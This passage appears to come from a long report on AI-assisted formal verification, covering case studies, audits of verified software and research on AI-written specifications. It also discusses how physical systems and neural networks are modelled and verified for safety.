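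The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), reports "over three million", so the two documents presumably count different things. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. A reviewer who reads 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read them carefully once. Later projects could reuse the lines that describe the processor, so their reviewers would have less to read.

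The verified program is again a harness, which handles one-to-one sessions and messages but does not include all of libsignal, as EconoTimes reports in *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The proof also can't stop spyware on a user's phone from reading messages off the screen.

### Projects in which people did more of the work

In reports from earlier in 2026, AI has a much smaller role. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, worked on cryptographic code that lets one computer check that another has run a program correctly. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes the process. A tool translates Rust code into Lean, people write the specification or take it from a library, people and AI provers construct the proof, and Lean checks it.

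Their main example is a function that computes how many times to halve a table of numbers in one round of a longer procedure. Each halving lowers the table's "height" by one. Suppose the height is now 20 and must end at 8, new data must be added at height 15, and a round can include at most four halvings. The table is 12 halvings from its final height and five from the height where the new data is added. The function returns the smallest of 12, 5 and 4, which is 4.

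In February 2026 an AI prover called Aleph proved two theorems about this function. The first is that the result never exceeds the maximum per round, and the second is that it never exceeds the distance to the final height. Aleph first proved short lemmas about choosing the smaller of two numbers and then went through the function's cases. It found that only the second theorem needs the assumption that the current height is above the final one, because otherwise the subtraction would go below zero. As printed, the second theorem applies only when no new data is due, so it does not cover the example with 20, 8 and 15.

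AI did well on lemmas of this kind and on simple arithmetic. People still had to find loop invariants, prove the harder algebraic identities and decide what to assume about code outside the project. They also had to deal with tools that required different versions of Lean and with Rust features that the translators could not handle. Klaus and colleagues concluded that AI made people more productive at some tasks but did not fundamentally change the work.

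That assessment rested on two AI proofs and some informal experiments, and it was soon out of date. By September, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who had co-written it, reported in *The proof is in the spec* that with AI doing much of the proof work, they were attempting targets that would have been out of reach a few years before. They found that the bottleneck had moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions.

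The verification company Galois had a similar experience with an early version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert as its "project manager". Autonomous prover agents, like those in the Signal project, have since taken over some of that management.

One project, which verified the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for blockchains, produced a direct estimate of the time AI saved. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that rejects programs that might misuse references to data. The work took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. At 21 working days a month, that is about four to five times faster.

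AI agents can also build formal models of very large programs. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote CPython functions in Lean, line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the result. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, or 16 per cent of the code that needs checking. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The theorems are about the Lean copies, and only tests connect those copies to the C code that people run.

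| Target | What the proof covers | Size of proof | Reported time | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS quadcopter, before AI | Memory safety and handling of messages | – | 16 months | All of the work |
| 239 harnesses, Anthropic and Theorem | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million lines | A few weeks | Existing tests |
| One x86 program, Zellic and V12 | How a run ends once it reaches the program's own code | – | About six weeks, including the processor model | Expert guidance |
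| Signal harness, Google DeepMind | Secrecy and authentication | 6.5 million lines | – | Guidance on specifications |
| One Rust function, Runtime Verification | Two upper limits on its result | – | – | Specifications |
| Move borrow checker | Rules for the safe use of references | – | 27 working days; 5 to 6 months estimated without AI | – |
| CPython functions, Andrews and Zhang | Behaviour of copies written in Lean | 613,318 lines, including the copies | – | – |

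### How far to trust the reports

All these teams chose what to verify, and a team that spends a month on a failed proof has little reason to write about it. Anthropic is more open than most and, according to EconoTimes, is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove so that others can attempt them. Still, a company that depends on one library can't estimate the chance of verifying it from a list of 123 successes.

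Most of the people reporting these results also have something to sell. This matters less for the proofs, which anyone can recheck once they are public, than for the reported weeks of human work, which nobody can rerun. But Anthropic is releasing proofs only for targets that needed no code changes, which leaves out the programs that Claude had to fix first.

Anthropic and Google sell AI models, so they benefit if verification looks automatic, while Runtime Verification and Galois sell expertise and benefit if experts still look necessary. Google's system and Runtime Verification's September report both indicate that AI can do much of the proof search while people stay involved in the specification. This is easier to believe because companies with opposing commercial interests both report it.

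The estimates of time without AI are weak because none of the teams verified the same program both with and without it. The ratio for the Move borrow checker depends on a guess about how long the proof would have taken by hand. That guess could be wrong in either direction, though people often underestimate how long difficult projects will take. If the proof would have taken a year by hand, AI saved more time than the published figures imply.

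Comparisons with seL4 are even less reliable because the harness proofs establish a far weaker property. Dividing seL4's 20 person-years by a day and a quarter per harness gives a ratio in the thousands, which ignores this difference. The Signal proofs would make a better comparison because their specification is much richer. A figure for the human hours they took would be more useful than another record for lines of proof.

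### Which costs fell

Proof search became cheaper. Before AI provers existed, no team of specialists could have produced 239 proofs about machine code in a few weeks. Once proof search is cheap, the other costs limit the total saving, and the case reports are more encouraging than the benchmarks about some of them.

The need to redesign software for verification has almost disappeared. The HACMS researchers had to rewrite a quadcopter's software, but Anthropic, Zellic and Google DeepMind all worked with compiled programs, so owners only have to change their code where it contains a bug.

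Modelling also became cheaper, partly because AI helps build the models and partly because teams can reuse one model for many programs. A $500,000 processor model used for a single program would make up most of the total cost, but spread over 239 harnesses it would add about $2,100 to each.

Some specifications took more work than others. Where a fuzzing test already existed, turning it into a requirement took almost no work, and thousands of other tests could be used in the same way. But very few tests express what a program is supposed to achieve. For that, somebody still has to decide what to require, as the Signal team did, and somebody has to read the result.

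AI can make formalization so easy that people are tempted to skip this step. Tolmach and Klaus discuss how Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, asked Claude to formalize one of Anthropic's software packages and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct.

The reports contain almost no evidence about upkeep. A proof about compiled code applies to one exact sequence of instructions. A new release of the library changes that sequence, and a new version of the compiler can change it even if the source code stays the same. If every release needed a new proof at the guessed price of $9,000, a library with one harness and monthly releases would cost $108,000 a year to keep verified. AI may well repair an old proof for a small fraction of the price of a new one. But until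 somebody reports doing this over many releases, it is unclear whether the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software could afford to keep such a guarantee.

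## Audits of verified software: errors in specifications and assumptions

Auditors have found faults in the specifications and trusted base of verified software, and researchers have measured how often AI writes a specification that differs from what people asked for. These findings mainly test the bet's second claim, that AI makes specifications cheap. Nearly all of them concern software components, though several faults were in surrounding code that a guarantee about a whole system would have to cover.

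### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

*The Specification Spectrum*, an article on Imperial College London's website, recommends testing AI-written code against general properties instead of single examples. Its test for a sorting function tries thousands of random lists and checks one property of each result r₁, …, rₘ:

*r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₘ*

The article's test for a sorting function checks only that no two elements of the result are in the wrong order, so a function that always returns an empty list passes. If this property were the whole specification, somebody could prove that function correct. The missing requirement is that every value occurs as often in the result as in the input, so that 3, 1, 3 can only become 1, 3, 3. The article presents its test as an improvement on checking that 1, 3, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3, but that single example would have ruled out the function that returns an empty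 list.

Experts can also miss errors in specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification requires every element of the result to occur in both lists and forbids duplicates, but it doesn't require the result to include all the shared elements, so an empty list satisfies it. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". An automated check found the gap by taking examples with known correct outputs, altering the outputs, and looking for altered ones that the specification still accepted.

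A small change in word order can have a similar effect in mathematics. A continuous function f on a suitable set has a maximum, which means that some x satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares this with a Lean version in which, for every y, some x satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x). The second statement is trivial because x can be y. Both statements are well-formed in Lean, and an AI prover that proves the trivial one appears to have succeeded.

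Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the zlib compression format. One of its main theorems is roughly this:

*For any data smaller than 1 GB, decompressing the compressed data returns the original.*

On its own, this theorem guarantees less than its name suggests. It would hold even for a program that copied data unchanged in both directions, because it doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller or readable by other zlib programs. It also doesn't cover how the decompressor handles data that lean-zip's own compressor did not produce, which is what an attacker would send. The project has other proofs about parts of the format.

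### 105 million runs against lean-zip

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an April 2026 audit of lean-zip. The auditor removed every theorem and all the documentation, because Claude might have given up if it could tell the code was verified, and then had Claude attack the rest. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on past attacks on zlib software. The verified code produced no memory errors. Four inputs caused crashes, and the audit found two faults, both outside the proofs.

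One fault was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which no theorems covered. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes made lean-zip run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the recorded size first.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. For an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. This sum is a 64-bit number, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may read far more data than that into the space. Another 156-byte archive could trigger this. When the audit appeared, the fault affected every version of Lean and a fix was pending.

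Any proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime is correct, so no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed this fault. Proofs about compiled machine code, like Anthropic's, cover the instructions of the libraries compiled into the program, so they would have had to deal with it. Keles welcomes that approach but thinks it still requires trusting a huge amount, including its models of the processor and of Linux.

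The clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence than it seems that the proofs prevented bugs. Lean protects ordinary programs from most memory errors even without proofs, and Claude, which had not seen the proofs, attributed the result to Lean's type system. Fuzzers also mostly detect crashes and memory errors, so all 105 million runs could have missed a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes without crashing, which is the kind of error the round-trip theorem rules out.

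Researchers had found faults outside the proofs of verified software before. The audit cites a 2011 study that tested compilers on random programs and found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

### A wrong specification beside correct code

Cryspen, which some reports call CE Labs, develops libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library. After outsiders reported vulnerabilities in libcrux, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) then reported three bugs involving ML-KEM, a standard method, expected to resist quantum computers, for agreeing on secret keys.

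Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM contained a rounding error in the step that expands a d-bit number y by computing 3329 · y / 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program can round this way by adding half the divisor, here 2ᵈ⁻¹, before it divides and drops the remainder. The specification instead added 1664, which is right for the opposite step, where the program divides by 3329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification therefore gave 1664/2 = 832 instead of 0.

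The Rust code used the correct number, so it could not have been proved to meet the specification, and attempting the proof would have exposed the mistake. But the build settings made the checker accept the proof without checking it, and the error stayed in the specification from August 2024. The second bug was also in the specification, which left out a conversion that the code performed correctly.

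The third was a false lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in one bit. A developer had apparently copied it from the one-bit case. The checker would have rejected it, but by default the build skipped modules that took a long time to check, and no automated build overrode that default. The project's status page still listed the module as fully verified.

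By April, *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) had counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six of the company's projects. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) analyses thirteen in two of its libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal, and four were in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed greatly in how clearly their developers documented what they had proved and in whether automated builds ran the proofs.

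Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which sells security audits and had a bitter public dispute with Cryspen, so its judgements about motives deserve caution, but the arithmetic is easy to check. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), written from the other side of the dispute, describes a similar pattern over nine years of HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers twice had to correct a specification. Users more often found bugs in the supporting C code, which consisted of 1,800 unverified lines alongside 135,000 lines generated from verified source.

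Easier proof search would have helped with all three ML-KEM bugs. The team had left proofs unfinished or unchecked because they were slow and laborious, and completing them would have exposed the wrong specifications. But a proof exposes a wrong specification only if the code disagrees with it, so if an AI writes both from the same misunderstanding, the proof will succeed.

### Where the cost goes when proofs are cheap

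Several people who work on verification argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the work shifts to specifications, models and human review. Tolmach and Klaus illustrate this with a queue that several threads use at once. Before proving anything about it, someone must decide whether to require memory safety, first-in-first-out order or a guarantee that no thread can block the others. They must also decide what to assume about whether memory can run out and which operations other threads can interrupt.

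Lahiri, at Microsoft Research, uses "intent formalization" to mean translating what users want into checkable requirements, which may range from a few tests to a complete specification. Only the user can settle whether the requirements are right. A request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or dropping every number that repeats (1, 3, 4), and a program can be proved correct for either meaning.

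For a single project, as the cost formula showed, this only means a larger share of a smaller total cost. But the total amount of review could still grow, because Keles sees far more software being called "formally verified". In December 2025 he wrote that AI was bringing formal verification into the mainstream. By November 2026 he thought this hard to dispute, and guessed that AI had multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount called "formally verified" by perhaps a thousand. When such projects were rare, readers could assume that nobody would spend years proving something trivial, and peer reviewers and later users examined the definitions. A specification that an AI wrote in an afternoon comes with no such assurance. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties proved.

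Some of the extra work falls on programmers. In a small trial published in September by Tweag (2026), a software company, one programmer found AI-written proofs very promising but doubted that making an AI write code to a tight specification was an efficient way to program.

### How often AI writes the wrong specification

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked six models to write formal specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Each specification had to define which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. In one example, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the answer is 1, counting from zero. A specification that only requires a 20 at the reported position also accepts the wrong answer 3.

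The researchers turned each specification into a runnable program and tested it on valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. Many of these test cases came from contestants who had designed inputs to break one another's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's on 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1 per cent. Opus 4.6 had written arguably valid specifications for nearly all of CLEVER's very short functions, so its score dropped sharply on longer problems with stricter tests. Each attempt had a budget of $2.50, and newer models would probably do better.

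The difficulty of the problems does not fully explain the wrong specifications. Of the 187 problems that Codex failed to specify and on which the researchers could also test its programming, it wrote a correct Python program for 153. These models were better at writing code than specifications, though Kleppmann's hope that specifications will be the quick part of the work may hold for people with experience.

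*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) examined 7,081 AI-written specifications that each came with a program and a valid proof. Only 42.3 per cent passed all of the researchers' checks, which included tests and a comparison with a reference specification. The checks for fully empty specifications, which allow any output or no input, flagged only 104, or 1.5 per cent.

The figure of 42.3 per cent overstates the danger. A specification also failed if it guaranteed more than the reference did, for example by covering inputs that the reference excluded. A buyer needs it to guarantee only at least as much, which the researchers could prove for 69.4 per cent. Some of the remaining 30.6 per cent may also have been adequate, since failing to prove this doesn't make it false. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o, were also old by the time of publication. Even so, a buyer could not rely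 on a specification just because it came with a proof.

AI translation is less reliable when the original contains a mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it translated 2 per cent of correct steps unfaithfully (18 of 1,038), compared with 19 per cent of incorrect steps (22 of 117). A student's mistake often produced Lean code that did not compile, and the system corrected the mistake to make the code compile. *FaithformBench* (2026) found high rates of such silent correction in all four specialized translation models it tested, and much lower rates in general models.

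Tolmach and Klaus discuss one of its examples, which contains the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 9 · 5 = 45. A specialized model translated the step but declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

The same weakness affects software. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a C program that might or might not meet it. A faithful specification should make verification fail if the program is wrong. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the 903 buggy programs. Most other attempts failed in ways that gave no false assurance, such as not compiling. But 185 of the 2,709 attempts led to a successful proof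 for a buggy program. An automatic classification found that the specification had copied the program's wrong behaviour in 111 of these and was too weak to expose the bug in the other 74.

GPT-5.5 got a proof for 25.2 per cent of the correct programs and 3.7 per cent of the buggy ones. If it checked equal numbers of each, about one in eight of the programs it "verified" would be buggy. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, which probably made them perform worse, but an error rate anywhere near this would defeat the purpose of a proof.

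Human-written specifications are an imperfect standard for judging AI-written ones. Wang, Jiang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious reference specifications from 762 and found probable defects in 36. After they repaired one, ten of the eleven AI-written specifications that had failed the comparison with it were equivalent to the corrected version. Many of CLEVER's human-written specifications were also wrong.

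### Requirements that many programs share

One reply to the specification bottleneck is that some valuable properties need almost no specification. "This program never crashes" means nearly the same thing for an image viewer as for a web server, so nobody has to ask what the user intended. This is why Anthropic and Theorem could reuse existing fuzzing tests for 123 libraries.

The first six vulnerabilities that Symbolic Software discussed in Cryspen's libraries offer a rough test of how far such properties reach:

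| Fault | Shared property that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| Wrong output on some kinds of processor | None |
| No check for an all-zero shared secret | None |
| A message counter that wraps round to zero | No arithmetic overflow |
| Signatures with a second valid form | None |
| A key-processing step applied twice | None |
| A malformed message that stops the program | No crashes |

The counter fault was one of the most serious, because each message needs a different counter value and reusing one can let an attacker forge messages. Shared properties would have excluded two of the six faults, including this one. They would probably exclude a larger share in C programs, because C does not prevent most memory errors, while Rust, the language of these libraries, does. The other four faults involve cryptographic rules that somebody has to know and write down.

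Even specifying that a program "never crashes" involves choices. Whether lean-zip's archive reader violates this property depends on how much memory the program is assumed to have. Hashing code often overflows integers on purpose, so a ban on overflow needs exceptions.

### An old program as the specification

A second reply is that billions of lines of existing software already define what their replacements should do. *lf-lean* used this idea for a textbook. For ordinary software, the theorem would be that the new program gives the same output as the old one for every input.

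A proof that a new program matches the old one also preserves the old one's bugs. Customers may want this if their own systems depend on those bugs, but security holes clearly should not be preserved. A team can instead require the new program never to crash, and to match the old one wherever the old one behaves safely. Even then, the new program could inherit a wrong rule about who may read a file.

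The old program also needs an accurate formal model, and AI does not reliably produce one from the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe SysMoBench, a benchmark whose team asked Claude to model how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method that lets servers agree on a shared record. Claude produced essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which had little to do with Etcd's code. The formal models written by leading AI systems scored close to 100 per cent for syntax but about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

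Tolmach and Klaus prefer a translator that follows fixed rules, because correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it. They also suggest testing the model against the original program, as Andrews and Zhang did for CPython. Such testing finds some errors with little effort.

Lahiri points out that most programming changes existing software rather than copying it. When a program is changed, the old version can still supply most of the specification. For example, the new version might need to behave as before except when the input list is empty. Someone has to state the exception and what should happen instead, but this is much less work than specifying the whole program.

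### Tests, counterexamples and a second AI

Automated checks can find many bad specifications before a person reads them. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), an AI drafts a Lean specification and about ten test cases. Lean checks that the draft is well formed, an AI judge looks for common mistakes, and random testing then searches for gaps. The developers also tried to prove in Lean that each test case satisfied the specification, but this took too many resources even for simple cases.

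Wang, Jiang and colleagues measured how much such tests catch by making 943 small changes to good specifications. Their tests detected 771 of the changes, or 82 per cent. The most dangerous changes are those that weaken what a specification requires of the output, and the tests detected 334 of these 415, or 80 per cent. Many of the misses came from gaps in the test suite. In one task, the tests missed the deletion of the condition N > 0 because every invalid input in the suite also broke another condition.

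An AI judge does slightly worse than tests. When Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong, or 26 per cent. If tests miss 20 per cent of bad specifications, a judge misses 26 per cent and their mistakes are independent, only about 5 per cent will get past both. The true share is likely to be higher, because both probably miss the same subtle errors. A judge from a different company might have fewer weaknesses in common with the model that wrote the specifications.

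In a keynote on validation as AI's new bottleneck, Kim (2026) recommended treating each AI-written property as a conjecture, trying to prove it and testing whether it holds for the running software. If a proved property fails in testing, that suggests the model or an assumption is wrong. Such testing would have exposed the fault in the Lean runtime only if someone had thought to try an enormous array size.

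In both measurements, the researchers had an independent standard, such as a reference specification or a contest's official judge. For new software, the user has to provide that standard. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, is designed to take as little of the user's time as possible. It generates several candidate programs and finds an input on which they disagree. The user then says whether a particular output is right, without having to read any formal language. For example, the user might decide whether the shared elements of the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should include 2 once or twice. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent.

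These questions can only cover points on which the candidates differ. If every candidate for a messaging app used the same key forever, no question would reveal that someone who stole the key could read years of old messages. Somebody would have to know of this danger and ask for protection against it.

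## Evidence on modeling the physical world

Software runs on machines built to follow exact rules, but a proof that an AI system will not hurt anyone also has to cover what happens outside the machine, so somebody has to write down how those surroundings behave. Evidence about this work bears on the bet's second claim, that AI makes world models as well as specifications easy to produce. Most of it concerns the third target, the effects of an AI system on the world, but the systems researchers have tested are small, such as pendulums, robot arms and simulated epidemics.

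### A thermostat in a draughty room

The thermostat in the earlier example halves the gap between actual and desired temperature every minute. In a real room people open doors and the sun comes out, so the gap also changes for reasons that the thermostat does not control. If x is the gap in degrees and w is the disturbance during one minute, then:

*next x = 0.5x + w*

If w always lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a gap that starts at or below 0.2 degrees never exceeds 0.2, because each minute the gap halves to at most 0.1 and the disturbance adds at most 0.1. Without a limit on w, no bound on the gap could be proved, since a large enough disturbance could produce any gap.

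A safety proof needs a model that allows for everything that can happen, so it needs a limit on w rather than a prediction of w. Warm and cold disturbances may cancel out on average, which makes w = 0 the best single forecast, and under that forecast the gap shrinks to zero. The forecast could be excellent on average and still be no help with the worst minute of the year. Running a simulator many times has the same weakness as testing a program, since each run covers only one possible future.

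If real disturbances reach 0.15, two in a row take the gap from 0 to 0.15 and then to 0.225, which exceeds the limit. More disturbances of that size would push it towards 0.3. The proof is correct, but it applies only when disturbances stay within 0.1, and in this room they go above that.

An AI prover could find this proof instantly, but somebody still has to measure the disturbances in the room. Suppose an engineer records them for a week, about 10,000 minutes, and none exceeds 0.1. By a standard statistical rule, if an event does not occur in n independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its chance per trial is below 3/n. Here that limit is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow about 158 excessive disturbances a year. To be equally confident of fewer than one a year, the engineer would need three years of records with no excessive disturbances. Even that assumes that the minutes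 are independent and that the future resembles the past.

The engineer could more cheaply calculate how much heat can escape in a minute, from the size of the door and the coldest likely weather, or buy a stronger heater. If the heater leaves only a quarter of the gap each minute, disturbances of 0.15 are harmless, because 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.2. The thermostat can also check the model as it runs, a safeguard Ammann wants in such systems. It can subtract 0.5x from the next x to find each disturbance, and raise an alarm if the result is outside the limit. An alarm is useful in a warm room, where somebody can fix the problem, but it would come too late for a released pathogen.

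### Certificates

A Lyapunov function has to be zero at the system's resting point, positive everywhere else, and falling along every path the system can take. A disturbance such as a gust can move the system away from rest and make the function rise, so when there are disturbances, engineers require it to fall only when the system is outside some acceptable region. For the thermostat, the size of the gap, |x|, meets this requirement because its next value is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, which is smaller than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.2.

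For random disturbances, a suitable certificate is a supermartingale, a quantity whose average next value is never higher than its present value. Suppose that a reservoir rises by 1 cm each day with probability 1/3 and otherwise falls by 1 cm. Let M be 2 to the power of the number of centimetres above today's level. Tomorrow M will either double or halve, and its average will be:

*1/3 · 2M + 2/3 · M/2 = M*

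If a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. M starts at 1, and a rise of 10 cm would make it 1,024, so the chance that the water ever rises that far is at most 1 in 1,024. This short calculation covers every possible sequence of wet and dry days. Ammann wants specifications in a similar form, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

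The limit is very sensitive to the model. If the daily chance of a rise is 0.4 instead of 1/3, M grows on average and can't be used to certify the limit. The true chance of a 10 cm rise is then (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 1 in 58, which is 18 times the supposed limit.

No general method exists for finding a Lyapunov function by hand, so researchers train neural networks to be one. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of this process. A learner trains a small network on sampled states until it appears to meet the conditions for a Lyapunov function. A verifier then searches the whole region of interest for states that break one of those conditions, and any it finds go into the training data for another round. When the verifier shows that no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate.

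Each neuron in the network outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network therefore divides the space of states into regions, and its output forms a flat, tilted surface over each. Such a surface is lowest at a corner of its region, so the verifier can show that the output is positive by evaluating only the corners. It then checks in each region that the output falls as the system moves. In one example, a network with eight neurons produced 16 regions, and the first candidate failed in ten of them.

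| System | State variables | Neurons in the certificate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations with no polynomial Lyapunov function | 2 | 16 | 8 seconds |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 16 | 11 seconds |
| Two-joint robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 42 | 53 minutes |
| Epidemic spreading among ten places | 10 | 24 | 77 seconds |

These times include training. On the robot arm, two rival tools timed out after an hour and a third returned an error. The arm took about 40 times as long as the epidemic model despite having fewer variables, so the number of variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking this type of certificate is co-NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist.

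Other researchers have extended the idea to systems with disturbances and chance. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses six simulated systems to test certificates that allow for limited disturbances, and notes that the computation needed for verification grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, applies the same combination of training and checking to random systems. Giacobbe (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, reports that learned certificates outperformed leading academic and commercial tools on a standard set of chip designs. Chips are an easier case in one respect, because the design supplies most of the model.

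The researchers also supplied the equations in the Hyperlyve tests. These equations assume that the robot arm's links are exactly one unit long, with masses of 0.8 and 2.3. When a real arm picks up a parcel, its equations change and the certificate no longer applies. These results are good evidence that AI can reduce the work of producing certificates for small systems, but they don't include the work of modelling.

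### How large a neural network can be

If a neural network controls the system, the proof has to cover the network too. Most verifiers calculate limits on the network's output layer by layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds them. A verifier that tracks only ranges calculates that the sum lies between −4 and 4, but the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2.

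If the output must stay below 3, the crude method fails to prove that it does, even though it does. Better verifiers avoid this failure by expressing their limits in terms of the original inputs. When the limits are still too loose, a verifier can split the range of inputs and check each part separately, but the number of parts can grow exponentially.

Researchers have compared these tools in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the tasks, some of which appear here:

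| Task in 2025 | Parameters in the network | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadcopter controller | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classification with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The table lists what the tools had to try to prove, and they could not prove all of it. The requirements also get weaker as the networks get larger. For the quadcopter, the tools had to show stability throughout a region. For the image classifiers, they typically had to show that tiny changes to one picture cannot change its label, and some of the VGG16 tasks let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers were given fewer layers because transformers are hard to verify, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images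 correctly.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranks thirteen tools, up from seven the year before, and still calls neural network verification an open problem. One entrant's 2026 task list includes the VGG16 task from 2022 and the vision transformer task from 2023, so the hard tasks have not changed much.

The competition has also had trouble with rounding, much like the absolute-value program with its 32-bit numbers. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds at every step. Close to the limit, one tool could prove a property while another produced an apparent counterexample, and under the old rules both might have counted as correct. The organisers no longer count a counterexample as a refutation if it works only within a small tolerance.

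Memory is another constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes to store its roughly one billion weights, before verification begins. Splitting everything between two graphics processors halved the peak memory for a network of this size, but in deeper networks it made the limits far too loose to be useful. Splitting only the weights left the limits unchanged and saved a little over a third of the peak memory on the networks they tested. More hardware will help, but leading language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

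A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs may have to try them all, so verification is feasible only if the permitted inputs have a compact formal description. A method that examines the weights could in principle avoid this, but the competition results give little reason to expect one soon for networks as large as language models. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI are therefore more likely to work if they leave the large model unverified and use it to produce small programs and networks that people can check.

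### Models that AI has built

AI already does some of the modelling in these tests. In the quadcopter task that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a small neural network trained to imitate the aircraft's motion replaces the equations for that motion. In another task, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Because nobody can write an equation for what the camera will see, a second network generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Together, the generator and the controller form a network with four inputs instead of one for every pixel.

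People could hardly do the generator's job by hand, but a proof based on the generator covers only the images it can produce. If nobody photographed the taxiway in snow, the generator may never produce a snowy image, and a proof about the controller would not apply when there is snow.

In the thermostat formula, model error adds to the disturbance. If a learned model of the room is wrong by up to 0.05 degrees a minute and real disturbances reach 0.1, the total is 0.15 and the guaranteed limit rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Someone has to establish the 0.05 bound, but test data show the error only under the conditions tested.

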